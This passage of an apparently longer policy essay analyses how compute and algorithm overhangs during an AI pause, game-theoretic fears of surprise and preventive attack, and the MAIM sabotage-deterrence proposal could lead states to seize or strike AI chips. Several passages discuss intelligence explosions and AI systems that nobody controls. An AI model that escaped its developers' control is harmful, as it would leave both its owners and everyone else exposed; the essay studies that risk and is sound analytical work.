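Even under the weakest rule, a year of AI research would take about three weeks by 2040, so the case for worrying about an overhang does not depend on the exact number. The claim that the research would be over within a day does depend on it, and nobody has observed AI research at 10,000 times today's compute. A rule that holds for the first tenfold increase in compute may fail by the fourth.

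Chip production might also grow more slowly than in Plan A. If the stock tripled each year, as it did in 2025, it would be 27 times as large after three years. By the AI Futures Project's rule, the explosion would then be about ten times faster and take five weeks.

Some research takes time however many chips are available. One commenter on *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* gives the example of an experiment whose results arrive after a week. Researchers who need those results to design the next attempt must wait for them. If such waiting makes up 5 percent of a year's work, or 18 days, then speeding up everything else 600-fold would cut the year's work to about 19 days, not 14 hours. The 25-fold speed-up of 2033 would cut it to 32 days instead of 15. AI researchers might find ways round many of these delays, but to do a year's work in a day they would have to avoid nearly all of them at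 the first attempt.

Sceptics often cite another bottleneck, a shortage of chips for experiments, as a reason to expect gradual progress. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* gives the usual reply that better researchers get more out of the same hardware, and says that about half of the growth in AI since 2020 came from doing so. The objection is much weaker in a pause with growing compute anyway, because the overhang supplies the missing chips. Forethought worries most about the case where a lack of compute would have prevented an intelligence explosion in 2030, since such a pause could make possible an explosion that would never have happened otherwise. Speeding up an explosion that was coming in any case, and was almost certain to end in disaster, would do little extra harm.

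Another commenter on the essay argues that there may be no explosion because current language models gain deep new skills only through retraining, which is too slow for them to do original research much faster than people. A third replies that the models may already have enough technical ability to design successors without that limit. The second commenter still thinks the growing stock of chips has made an explosion more dangerous, because human researchers could find a way around the limit themselves and would then have all those chips to run it on.

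*Plan A by AI 2040* questions what the speed implies. The reviewer expects the danger to depend mostly on how well researchers understand AI safety when the explosion begins, and a long pause would improve that understanding. People and AI systems could also choose to go more slowly than the hardware allows. These points address the fear of losing control of AI reasonably well, but they are less reassuring about the military balance, because a government that has broken an agreement to get ahead of its rival has a strong reason to hurry.

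### The overhang of unused algorithms

Unused algorithms can pile up during a pause, just as chips can. Under Plan A, companies may keep researching new algorithms but must publish what they find, and a consortium of the member countries decides which methods are too dangerous to use. Over the years, the banned methods would become a second overhang, because a state that broke the agreement could start using all of them at once.

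Unlike chips, these algorithms do not need to be seized, because both sides already have them. They do not change the balance of chips between them, but they make every chip more productive. If the banned methods cut the computation needed by a factor of ten, the 100,000 chips in the earlier example would finish in 3 days instead of 29, and a million chips would finish in 7 hours. Only the cheater would benefit until its rival noticed and began using the same methods.

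Forethought thinks the gain in capability would be almost instantaneous. That may overstate the speed for methods that need a new training run, particularly if nobody has been allowed to test them at full scale. One of Forethought's readers calls software progress much less predictable than hardware growth. If so, neither government could be sure how much the unused methods would help until somebody tried them.

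Published algorithms would also make captured chips easier to use, because a state without a leading AI developer could learn much of what it lacked from them. It would still need a large cluster. A participant in the discussion of the plan by the AI Futures Project estimates that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress helps only with large amounts of compute. If that is right, the two overhangs reinforce each other, since the banned methods would be most useful to whoever controlled the most chips.

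A treaty that limited only the compute used in training would produce less of this second overhang, but it would also be a weak pause. As Finke notes, AI would keep improving through better data and algorithms, because developers could use each advance as it came. Secrecy might also reduce the overhang. In the same discussion, one participant proposed restricting the spread of new methods and stationing American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories. That would keep the methods from smaller states and private groups, but another participant answered that both governments would still know of any breakthrough, and each could run it secretly on its own chips.

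## Why fear of losing chips can make a state move first

A government that does not want to fight over chips may still attack because it fears losing its own. It may suspect that its rival is about to strike. It may see so large an advantage in surprise that it trusts neither its rival's promises of peace nor its own. Or it may expect to be weaker later and prefer to fight now. *Causes of War*, Baliga and Sjöström's (2024) survey of the game theory of conflict, calls a war pre-emptive if it forestalls an immediate attack and preventive if it forestalls a long-term shift in power. The two call for different remedies, since an inspector's report can calm a government that fears an attack this week but will not help one that expects its rival to overtake it within two years.

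### Fear of a surprise attack

The economist Thomas Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two sides that both wanted peace could frighten each other into war. In a chapter on the same subject in *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) describes a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. Schelling notes that two business partners have the same problem if either could run off with their joint assets. The partners are a closer match for states with AI chips, because a partner who runs off keeps the money.

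A small game shows how much trust two states need to keep the peace. Each can wait or move, where moving means trying to seize the other's chips. The table gives the value of each outcome to one state, and the game is the same for its rival.

| | Rival waits | Rival moves |
|---|---|---|
| State waits | 10 | 0 |
| State moves | 8 | 4 |

Suppose the state thinks its rival will wait with probability q. Waiting is worth 10q on average, and moving is worth 8q + 4(1 − q), or 4 + 4q. Waiting is better only if q is above 2/3. Both states prefer peace (worth 10) to a successful surprise attack (worth 8), but a state that sees more than a one-in-three chance of attack should still move.

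Seizure raises that threshold. If capturing usable chips raises the value of moving alone from 8 to 9, the state must be at least 80 percent sure that its rival will wait. If it raises the value above 10, moving is better whatever the rival does. The victim may also lose more than if the chips were destroyed, because the attacker can now use them. If being caught waiting is worth −2 instead of 0, and moving alone is worth 9, the threshold rises to about 86 percent.

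Protecting chips has the opposite effect. If a state that is caught waiting does no worse than in an open fight, its payoff rises from 0 to 4. The crisis is then stable, because waiting is the better choice unless an attack is certain. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the US AI industry more resilient, which would have this effect if enough chips stayed in American hands after an attack. Schelling goes further, arguing that each side may gain by protecting the other. If two distrustful partners keep separate padlocks on their vault and one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

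Schelling found that fear of attack need not grow as each side worries about the other's worry, provided both sides are rational and know how likely each is to attack through recklessness or error. Suppose that this chance is 25 percent on each side. When moving alone is worth 8, both states can tolerate the risk, so both wait and the chance of attack stays at 25 percent on each side. If captured chips become slightly more valuable, so that moving alone is worth 9, neither state can tolerate a risk above 20 percent, and both attack.

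Fear can still build gradually in two ways, the first of which is through false alarms. Any warning system will sometimes miss a real attack and sometimes report one that is not happening. A government that becomes more afraid will accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer attacks, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival sees this and lowers its own standard of evidence too. Chips under treaty monitoring could produce many ambiguous signals, such as a power cut, a failed camera or an inspector delayed at the gate.

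A state may also move first because it is unsure what kind of rival it faces. Baliga and Sjöström describe how a small chance that the rival is a committed aggressor can set off a cascade. Suppose 10 percent of the governments a state might face would attack in any circumstances. Another 15 percent would attack if they saw a 10 percent risk of being attacked, which raises the risk to 25 percent. A further 25 percent would attack at a risk of 20 percent, so the risk rises to 50 percent. The remaining governments have the payoffs in the table and would have waited at any risk below a third, but now they attack too. Talks and gestures of goodwill that involve real sacrifice can sometimes halt the cascade, but Baliga and Sjöström conclude that in general only a binding peace treaty can rule it out.

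### When no promise of peace is credible

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon doubted that this kind of fear often causes war by itself. He argued that if both states prefer to wait, they should be able to tell each other so and avoid a fight. War is harder to avoid when each state would gain by attacking an opponent that kept a promise to wait.

Fearon compares this to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. With no sheriff to enforce a truce, neither can trust the other to keep one. Repeated dealings, which might keep two traders honest, don't help here because a gunslinger killed in the first round can't retaliate later.

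He then asks when two states could divide something between them so that neither wanted to fight. Let the thing in dispute be worth 1, and let x be state A's share. If A attacks first, it wins with probability p_f. If it is attacked, it wins with probability p_s. War costs the two sides c_A and c_B, measured on the same scale. A will keep the peace if its share is at least what it would expect from attacking:

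x ≥ p_f − c_A

B will keep the peace if the remainder, 1 − x, is at least 1 − p_s − c_B, which means that

x ≤ p_s + c_B

A share that satisfies both conditions exists only if

p_f − p_s ≤ c_A + c_B

Peace can therefore hold only if striking first raises a side's chance of winning by no more than the two sides' combined costs of war. Suppose that war costs each side 0.1, so the gap can be at most 0.2. If A wins with probability 0.55 when it strikes first and 0.45 when B does, the gap is 0.1, and neither side gains by attacking as long as A's share is between 0.45 and 0.55. If the probabilities are 0.65 and 0.35, the gap is 0.3. A and B then each need a share of at least 0.55 to refrain from attacking, but the shares can only add up to 1.

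Capturing chips widens the gap only if the captor can use them in time. Fearon shows that a first-strike advantage can eliminate the range of acceptable deals only if the chance of winning depends on who goes first. If striking first merely reduces the attacker's losses, the range shrinks but does not disappear. He also suggests that weapons that make total victory and total defeat more likely, and stalemate less likely, may even favour peace, because states that care mainly about survival will be wary of the gamble. Some leaders might therefore hold back if they think superintelligence would leave one winner and one helpless loser.

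A state with a first-strike advantage may also be unable to use it in negotiations. Before the 1904 war with Russia, Japan's chief of staff thought his country had an even chance if it attacked at once. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win and refused to make real concessions. Fearon explains that Japan could not correct them by revealing its plans without ruining those plans. A government that had broken into a rival's data centre would face a similar problem, because proving the intrusion would let the rival end it. Rendall and colleagues warn that secret cyberattacks could lead two states into a confrontation that each thinks it has a good chance of winning.

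Fearon thought a first-strike advantage rarely rules out every peaceful bargain. European leaders in July 1914 believed strongly in the advantage of attacking first, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons until then, and military timing became a concern only late in the crisis. He thought a first-strike advantage usually makes other disputes harder to settle, because it leaves fewer deals that both sides would keep. Exposed chips may likewise make a crisis over Taiwan harder to end, though they are unlikely to cause a war between governments on good terms.

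### Acting before the balance shifts

A state may attack even when surprise gives it no advantage and it does not fear being attacked. Fearon traces preventive war to a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer a deal but at least one would later have reason to break it. The rising state would like to promise restraint, but both sides know it will be able to demand more once it is stronger.

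Suppose two states divide something worth 1 this year and 1 next year. If they fight, each side loses 0.1 by fighting, and the winner takes everything from then on. The declining state would win a war this year with probability 0.7, but next year with probability only 0.2.

- If it fights now, it expects 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3.
- If it waits, the most it can receive this year is 1. Next year its rival need offer it only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, since that is all it could expect from fighting. The total is 1.1 at best.

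The declining state therefore attacks, even though some deals would leave both states better off. If it received 0.7 each year, for example, it would have 1.4 in total, and its rival would have 0.6 instead of the 0.5 it expects from war. But next year the rival could take 0.9 without a fight, so the declining state can't rely on the rival's promise to settle for 0.3.

If the decline is smaller, peace can still hold. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 0.5, waiting could bring it up to 1.4, more than the 1.3 it expects from war. But if capturing chips at the outset raised its chance of winning today from 0.7 to 0.8, war would be worth 1.5, more than waiting could bring. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of AI for themselves or to deny them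 to a rival, and capturing chips could do both.

Fearon's full model has no final year. Let p_1 be the rising state's chance of winning now, p_2 its chance in every later period, and c_B the declining state's cost of war. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight that leaders give to each period relative to the one before. The declining state attacks if

δp_2 − p_1 > c_B(1 − δ)²

With δ at 0.9, a cost of 0.1 and even odds today, the declining state has reason to attack if the rising state's chance of winning will increase to about 0.56. The shift can be this small because the declining state would suffer the war's damage once but a weaker bargaining position for ever. How long leaders expect an AI lead to last therefore matters as much as how large they expect it to be. States have less reason to fight over a gap that spies or published research would soon close.

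The declining state in this model fears the peace terms it will have to accept, rather than invasion. If the leader in AI promised never to attack, its rivals would therefore not be reassured, because they might still expect it to dictate terms on trade, territory or technology. Fearon's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary. Russia might have gained by promising not to do this, but nobody could have enforced the promise.

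One remedy is for the rising state to hand over part of what makes it strong. Fearon notes that in classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory were expected to let others make compensating gains. Chips are far easier to divide than provinces, but a gift of chips strengthens whoever receives it. Baliga and Sjöström call this Ethelred's trap, after the English king who paid Danish invaders to leave, but they came back for more. Finland refused to cede some small islands to Stalin in 1939 partly because it expected him to use them to demand more, and the refusal led to war.

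Baliga and Sjöström report that a series of small, short-term deals can avoid the trap if power grows smoothly with resources. Chips come in small units, so two governments could in principle adjust the balance between them a little at a time. This would be much harder if a decisive system required a single cluster above a certain size, because the transfer that took a state past that size would matter more than all the others.

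### Leaders, laggards and third states

The three reasons do not apply equally to every state, and an agreed pause changes which of them is strongest.

| | In a race | In a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | Fears an attack before it can finish; has a preventive motive only if its rival is catching up | Fears that its rival will restart first; gains a preventive motive if its lead erodes |
| Laggard | Has the strongest preventive motive | Fears that the leader will restart first; gains a preventive motive as an end date approaches |
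| Third state hosting chips | Fears that a larger power will take the chips, and that its influence will vanish once somebody wins | Fears a sudden scramble for its chips if the pause fails |

In a race, the trailing state's prospects worsen each month that the gap grows, and it would gain proportionally more than the leader from captured chips. China is now behind the United States in compute, so in theory it has the stronger motive to move first, but most American chips are beyond its army's reach. China could try to sabotage them or turn to targets closer to home. If China took the lead, the United States would have the same motive and be better able to act on it, especially in the Gulf.

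The leading state may also expect its advantage to shrink. American officials might think that China's larger supply of electricity will let it build faster once it makes enough chips, and might prefer a confrontation before then. But the stronger side gains little from capturing chips that it could disable, so its first move is more likely to be sabotage or tighter export controls than seizure. If it fears an attack, it might instead requisition chips from its own companies to finish sooner, and its rival may see this as the start of a final push.

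A pause weakens the preventive motive at first, because neither side is pulling ahead, but fear of surprise becomes more important. If both states have idle chips that they could switch on within days, whoever restarts first gains a head start, and a government that suspects cheating will not want to be the last to leave the agreement. It can move first without attacking anyone, by taking back its own chips.

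The preventive motive can return as the pause goes on. As in Gan's model, a follower that keeps adding chips can catch up faster the longer it waits before cheating. A leader that saw its safety margin shrink this way might want to end the pause early. A fixed expiry date creates a similar motive for whichever side expects to be behind on that date. Negotiators could reduce the danger by renewing the agreement well before it expires.

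A third state usually cannot win the race, but it may fear becoming a battlefield. The United Arab Emirates might take control of American-owned chips on its soil if it thought Washington was about to remove or disable them. In a crisis, each great power could also want to seize a third country's chips before the other does. Schelling mentions a scenario, explored by the Australian scholar Arthur Lee Burns, in which a third party deliberately provokes a war between two others with an attack of unclear origin. A modern version would be a third party's cyberattack on an American cluster that appeared to come from China.

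### Would states prefer to hold back?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual case for racing to build superintelligence undermines itself. That case assumes that the first state to build it will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. A rival that believes this too has good reason to attack before the project is finished. It might bomb data centres and chip factories, or disable them by cyberattack, hoping to keep the war limited.

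According to Katzke and Futerman, a state could race without a serious risk of war only if one of three things were true. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would have no need to race them. It might hide its progress, but a project this large is very hard to conceal. Or its rivals might expect to win themselves, which implies a race so close that nobody has time for safety. Better security would not solve the problem, because rivals who can no longer keep up by stealing the leader's work may turn to force. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about such races in which states that were behind regularly resorted to military conflict. This is suggestive, but players in a game do not face the consequences of a real war.

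They model the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if its rival does but to race if its rival races. If their payoffs are read in the order that fits this description, a state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. If q is the probability that the rival holds back, the expected payoff is 10q for holding back and 1 + q for racing, so a state should hold back if it thinks q is above about 11 percent. Verification that is far from perfect could still give a state that much confidence.

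This result depends mostly on the low payoff for racing alone. Katzke and Futerman justify that payoff by the risks of war, of losing control of the system, and of concentrating so much power at home that democracy does not survive. Only the risk of war applies fully to a state that seizes its rival's chips, because the seizure weakens the rival even if the chips stay switched off and nothing dangerous is built. If moving alone were worth 8 in their game, the trust required would triple to 33 percent, and at 9.5 it would be 67 percent. An agreement that is stable against secret racing may therefore be much less stable against seizure.

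Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a rational government would race after all. In it, American officials believe they have a 90 percent chance of controlling superintelligence if they build it. If they do not build it, they see a 20 percent chance that China will, which they consider as bad as losing control. They therefore accept a 10 percent risk of disaster to avoid a 20 percent one. If inspections brought the chance of China building it below 10 percent, the officials would decide not to race.

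The 2025 RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* is named after a harsher game, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. The two models differ on how much a government would value winning alone. A government that prefers winning alone to a safe tie would race even if it trusted its rival to hold back, so restraint would require changing the payoffs.

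Rendall and colleagues (October 2026) weigh three dangers for a state that races: it may still be overtaken, it may provoke a war, or it may lose control of what it builds. The third danger lowers the value of winning, since an uncontrolled system would defeat its owner too. They report that 40 percent of the AI experts surveyed in 2023 saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. But they do not assume that leaders will act on such warnings. They quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang arguing that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind a rival.

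They advise the United States to put safety first, both alone and in cooperation with China, and to avoid provoking a race that China has not clearly joined. They point out that neither country has adopted the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls. Both points weaken any claim that either government is close to attacking over AI. They also mean that talk of an inevitable race could do damage by persuading Beijing that it has to run one.

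### Reasons to expect restraint

The cost of war is the strongest reason to doubt that either great power would attack the other to seize its chips. In Fearon's condition, the gap between a state's probability of winning if it strikes first and if it is struck first cannot exceed 1. So if the combined costs of war are greater than the whole value of what is in dispute, some peaceful division always exists. The costs of a nuclear exchange between the United States and China would almost certainly exceed the value of any number of data centres.

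This reasoning fails if leaders think their country's survival is at stake, because they may then see defeat as no better than war. Fearon himself considers such fears misplaced. In his essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he doubts that AI could free any state from nuclear retaliation, and so sees no case for an intensive arms race or pre-emptive attacks. Brundage, in the same volume, is less confident about how governments would behave. He warns that a state might feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first" if it believed its rival was close to neutralising its nuclear forces.

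Rendall and colleagues add that officials may not believe in superintelligence until they see it. They also doubt that an attack could reliably end a rival's programme, and they find it hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war over work that looks harmless from outside. They expect less restraint if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. The United States, after all, accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis to prevent a change in the balance of power.

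The record since 1945 is mostly reassuring. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union during the four years when it alone had nuclear weapons, and it considered but rejected an attack on China's nuclear programme before the first Chinese test in 1964. States have attacked weaker opponents more readily. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States attacked nuclear sites in Iran in June 2025. None of these three countries had nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

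Earlier history is less comforting. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon himself thinks preventive motives made German leaders more willing to run risks in 1914, but were only one of several causes of the war. The nuclear-age cases are a better guide to the United States and China today, but there are few of them, and in none did a government believe that its rival was months away from permanent dominance.

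Nuclear deterrence protects chips much less from hacking, or from seizure in a third country, than from an invasion of their owner's territory. No government could credibly threaten nuclear war over a hacked cluster or a data centre in the Gulf, so an attacker risks much less by taking one, and a modest first-mover advantage might justify it. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that a large military strike would be obvious but cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations might stay hidden. A victim that cannot tell who attacked it cannot reliably retaliate, so a rival that expects to escape blame has less reason to wait.

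## Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI projects

A data centre that is easy to hack or damage gives rivals a reason to attack, but the same weakness may discourage its owner from racing. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) proposed a strategy based on this deterrent effect, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, states deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. A government has little reason to spend heavily on a project it expects rivals to wreck before it pays off.

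### The case for MAIM

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claim that MAIM already describes the standoff between the leading AI powers. They argue that no capable government would let a rival turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance, and that sabotaging the rival would be fairly easy. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) list the weak points of AI projects. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to bury easily, most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer that tried to fix all of these weaknesses would fall behind its competitors.

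The argument applies whichever country is ahead. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, MAIM's inventors imagine China reaching the brink of superintelligence first, and suggest that the United States might threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres to stop it. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. This could start an intelligence explosion. It could also produce a system that nobody controls, so even the developer's allies would have a reason to object.

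The three also claimed that governments can make this standoff more stable. They proposed an escalation ladder, a known sequence of responses that starts with covert sabotage and rises through open cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres as a last resort. A developer that ignored a mild response would know that a harsher one could follow. Governments would also discuss which AI activities they would not tolerate, accept some verification of their data centres, and avoid fortifying them in ways a rival could take for a drastic escalation. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes a milder way to slow a rival, through information campaigns that stir up local opposition to data centres and to the electricity and water projects that serve them. These campaigns would damage no chips, and the target could hardly tell them from ordinary protest.

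In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, estimates how likely MAIM is to hold back AI if the United States leads. Delaney splits the argument into three steps. China must expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (70 percent likely). It must then sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months (60 percent). The United States must then back down instead of risking a world war (60 percent). Multiplying the three gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM holds back AI, even though each step is more likely than not. These figures are one researcher's judgements.

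### Acting before the rival succeeds

Under nuclear deterrence, a state protects the weapons it would use to retaliate after an attack. MAIM instead requires AI projects to stay exposed, because each state threatens to stop its rival's project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this threat to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. In their view, MAIM need only hold back superintelligence for some years, until states can move to a deterrence regime that they can verify, whereas nuclear deterrence has had to hold for decades.

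A strike on a rival's exposed data centres, unlike a strike on bombers on an open runway, leaves the rival able to retaliate, because states do not keep their means of sabotage inside data centres. Suppose two states have 100 chips each and the first wrecks half of the second's. The first then leads by 100 to 50, but the second still has its hackers and missiles and can wreck half of the first's chips in return. Both states are left with 50 chips, so the first has gained nothing by moving first.

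Seizure changes this result. If the first state captures 50 of its rival's chips in working order, it leads by 150 to 50. If the rival then destroys half of the first state's chips, the first state still leads by 75 to 50. A state could also gain by moving first if it had already fortified its data centres, or if better AI had closed the security gaps in its networks.

Delaney and a colleague, Peter Wildeford, objected that a victim of sabotage might not know whom to blame. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not depend on knowing who the saboteur is, because the risk of losing the project deters a developer either way. That risk does deter the developer, but it does not restrain a hidden saboteur. Hidden sabotage is also a poor warning, because large training runs break down so often that a developer might blame faulty hardware and carry on. To make the warning clear, the saboteur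 has to reveal that somebody objected and what they objected to, which makes retaliation more likely.

Cyber sabotage also puts the attacker under time pressure. An intruder loses access to a network once the owner finds and repairs the flaw that allowed it, and an attack often reveals that flaw. In a crisis, a government with secret access to a rival's cluster may use that access early for fear of losing it.

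### Seeing a dangerous project in time

MAIM requires governments to know roughly what their rivals are doing. Jason Ross Arnold warns that poor visibility and sudden jumps in AI capability could surprise them. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND worry that bad intelligence could prompt a premature attack. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that both problems raise the odds of conflict, but they blame the race to superintelligence, not MAIM. They point out that intelligence agencies need little encouragement to spy on a rival's AI, and they hope that states will add checks on the location of chips and inspections of data centres with the help of AI. This is a fair defence of MAIM against an unrestrained race, in which governments would know no more about their rivals, but it does little to help a government that has to decide whether to attack based on the evidence it has.

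CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* predicts that China will gather its chips into clusters of 100,000 or more, so that at least one Chinese developer can come close to matching the Americans. It also predicts that China will conceal both its strengths and its weaknesses, partly to avoid a premature clash. Clusters that large would make the leading Chinese project easier to find, but American officials who couldn't tell what it was doing might well assume the worst.

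Governments may also disagree about whether any project is worth attacking. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14, and argues that no single threshold would make a country all-powerful. Hendrycks and Khoja, responding to a similar objection from Wildeford and Delaney, argue that a small lead could grow very quickly once AI systems did all the research. If they are right, a rival would have to act on a forecast of the leader's progress, because the current gap would be a poor guide to the future one.

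Barnett and Scher think that deterrence needs red lines, the points at which a state would respond. In their view, states must be able to monitor these lines, communicate them clearly, and tie them to an activity they want to prevent, such as training a model with a certain level of hacking ability. But Delaney notes that a developer could advance in small steps, adding a little compute and lengthening its training runs each time, so that no single step seemed to justify an attack. Even the move to automated research could be gradual.

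Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a huge fleet of AI systems designing their own successors would be a clear enough case, and that deterrence can work without an exact line. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and no rival has tested where the limit is. But a cyberattack that blacks out a country is sudden and obvious, while a laboratory can hand over its research to AI one task at a time, and its own managers might disagree about when the work became fully autonomous.

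Rivals may also have too little time to respond. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years, long enough for rivals to intervene, and that governments could agree on an earlier red line if there were less time. Their answer is stronger in today's race than it would be after a long pause. With a growing compute overhang, a government that waited for proof of a recursion might have time for only one attempt at sabotage.

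### Keeping sabotage limited

Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance is the aggressive act, and that disrupting it is self-defence. American and Chinese leaders could both accept that principle and still disagree about which of them was seeking dominance.

Physical attacks would be a drastic step. Barnett and Scher observe that past sabotage has mostly happened in wartime, and they question whether leaders would order it. Delaney thinks governments now accept cyberattacks as normal, but that missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects are far outside current norms. Hendrycks and Khoja expect these norms to shift as officials grasp the danger, and note that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also think rational states that raced without cooperating would escalate anyway,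 and that an escalation ladder at least gives them chances to stop. Their comparison with Iran does not help much, because Iran could not answer an attack with nuclear weapons.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if developers learned to resist cyberattacks and covert sabotage, the lower rungs of the ladder, their rivals could threaten them only with missiles, and every dispute would carry a risk of nuclear war. Delaney therefore suggests that supporters of MAIM should oppose the very highest level of cybersecurity for AI laboratories. They should also want data centres built far from military bases and essential civilian services, so that sabotage would kill fewer people.

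Leaving networks open to saboteurs would also make it easier to steal model weights or take over the chips remotely. Frelinger and Mueller advised the United States to do the opposite and make its AI industry harder to knock out. Under mutually assured compute destruction, both sides would agree on how their chips stay vulnerable, so neither would have to leave its networks open. The blogger Zvi calls this a version of MAIM in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*.

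Sabotage may also fail to stop a determined rival. Rehman and colleagues argue that a state that halts its project out of fear loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well risk continuing. Abecassis adds that a state determined to build superintelligence could absorb the damage and carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats would still push such a state towards less risky kinds of research and make it spend heavily on protection. They add that if it refused every demand to negotiate, its rivals would at least know its intentions and could consider stronger measures. The effect of those measures would depend on how fast the state could replace what it lost, and Hendrycks and Khoja do not say how long rebuilding would take.

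### A model of strikes on compute

A quantitative model from 2026 estimates how long the destruction of chips would hold back the United States or China. It has four steps.

- It sets the amount of effective compute that a developer needs to build either a superhuman AI researcher or a superintelligence. Effective compute is raw computation adjusted for better algorithms, so an algorithm that halves the computation needed makes every chip count double.
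- It projects how many chips each country will have. China starts with about 14 percent of the world's compute and drops to 9 percent by the time of the strike, on the assumption that its legal imports, smuggling and remote rentals all shrink.
- It links progress in algorithms to compute, because researchers need chips for experiments and to run the AI systems that help them.
- It removes chips or factories and measures how much later the country reaches the target.

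The model's author compares strikes of increasing scope.

| Strike | What the attacker destroys | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, on data centres | 50 to 90 percent of existing compute | Very little delay |
| Minimal, on the supply chain | The few factories that make and package advanced chips | Peak delay nearly ten times as long, but only if the strike comes early |
| Medium | Data centres and factories together | Similar peak delay, but later strikes still work |
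| Maximal | Both, and then 90 percent of new compute every month | Much longer delay |

The first strike is weak because stocks of compute grow so fast. Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and its stock triples every year. If an attacker destroys 90 units and the country keeps building on schedule, it regains its original 100 units in about seven months. It adds 200 units in the first year after the attack and ends that year with 210 instead of 300. A year later it has 810 instead of 900, a shortfall of only 10 percent.

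Chip factories are a better target because they make future chips. There are fewer than a dozen leading ones, and destroying them would probably remove more than 90 percent of future compute for years. This would have less effect if the attacker waited until the rival had installed most of the chips it needs.

The author suggests thinking of strikes as a delay of roughly one to five years. For an attack in the last year before superintelligence, the delay is at most three years in every scenario. Even that would require hitting several dozen targets across data centres and the supply chain, and a single site can contain several buildings or grid connections that the attacker must hit separately.

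These results assume that the defender keeps building through the attacks and spends whatever is necessary to stay on schedule. Investors and insurers might refuse to pay for another billion-dollar facility that could be attacked, which would lengthen the delay unless the government paid instead. The results also assume that AI research speeds itself up, so that better algorithms soon make up for lost hardware. If that feedback is weaker, chips matter for longer and strikes achieve more. The model covers only physical attacks on compute, not hacking, sanctions or attacks on researchers.

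*Against racing to AGI* reaches a similar conclusion about the longer term, for a different reason. As algorithms and hardware improve and developers learn to train models across scattered sites, they will eventually be able to surpass today's best models without large data centres, so a rival would have no obvious building to attack.

### Handing the surviving chips to one project

A government under attack could take over its companies' remaining chips and give them to its leading AI developer. In the model, the government hands over 90 percent of the surviving compute and 90 percent of any built later, and the developer uses it all for research. This nearly cancels the delay from a medium strike. After a minimal strike, the leading project can end up with more compute than if nobody had attacked.

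Suppose a country has 100 units of compute, of which its leading developer controls 20. The developer uses 37 percent of its compute to serve customers, the share assumed in the model, which leaves 12.6 units for research. An attacker destroys half of the country's chips, including half of the developer's. If the government then gives the developer 90 percent of the surviving 50 units, the developer has 45 units for research, more than three times as many as before. The attacker would have to destroy more than 86 percent of the country's compute to leave the developer with less research compute than it had before the attack.

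This may exaggerate the defender's gain. The surviving chips would probably be too scattered for efficient training, American owners might go to court, and every business that relied on the transferred chips would lose them. But scattered chips can still run the AI systems that do research, and a government whose territory was under attack would face less resistance at home.

Seizing chips can also prolong a crisis. The defender may see no other way to recover from an attack. But when the attacker sees its rival devote nearly all its compute to the project the attack was meant to stop, it may conclude that it has to strike again. Either side could foresee this, so a government that feared a strike might seize its companies' chips in advance, and its rival might attack first to prevent that.

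### The pressure to strike early

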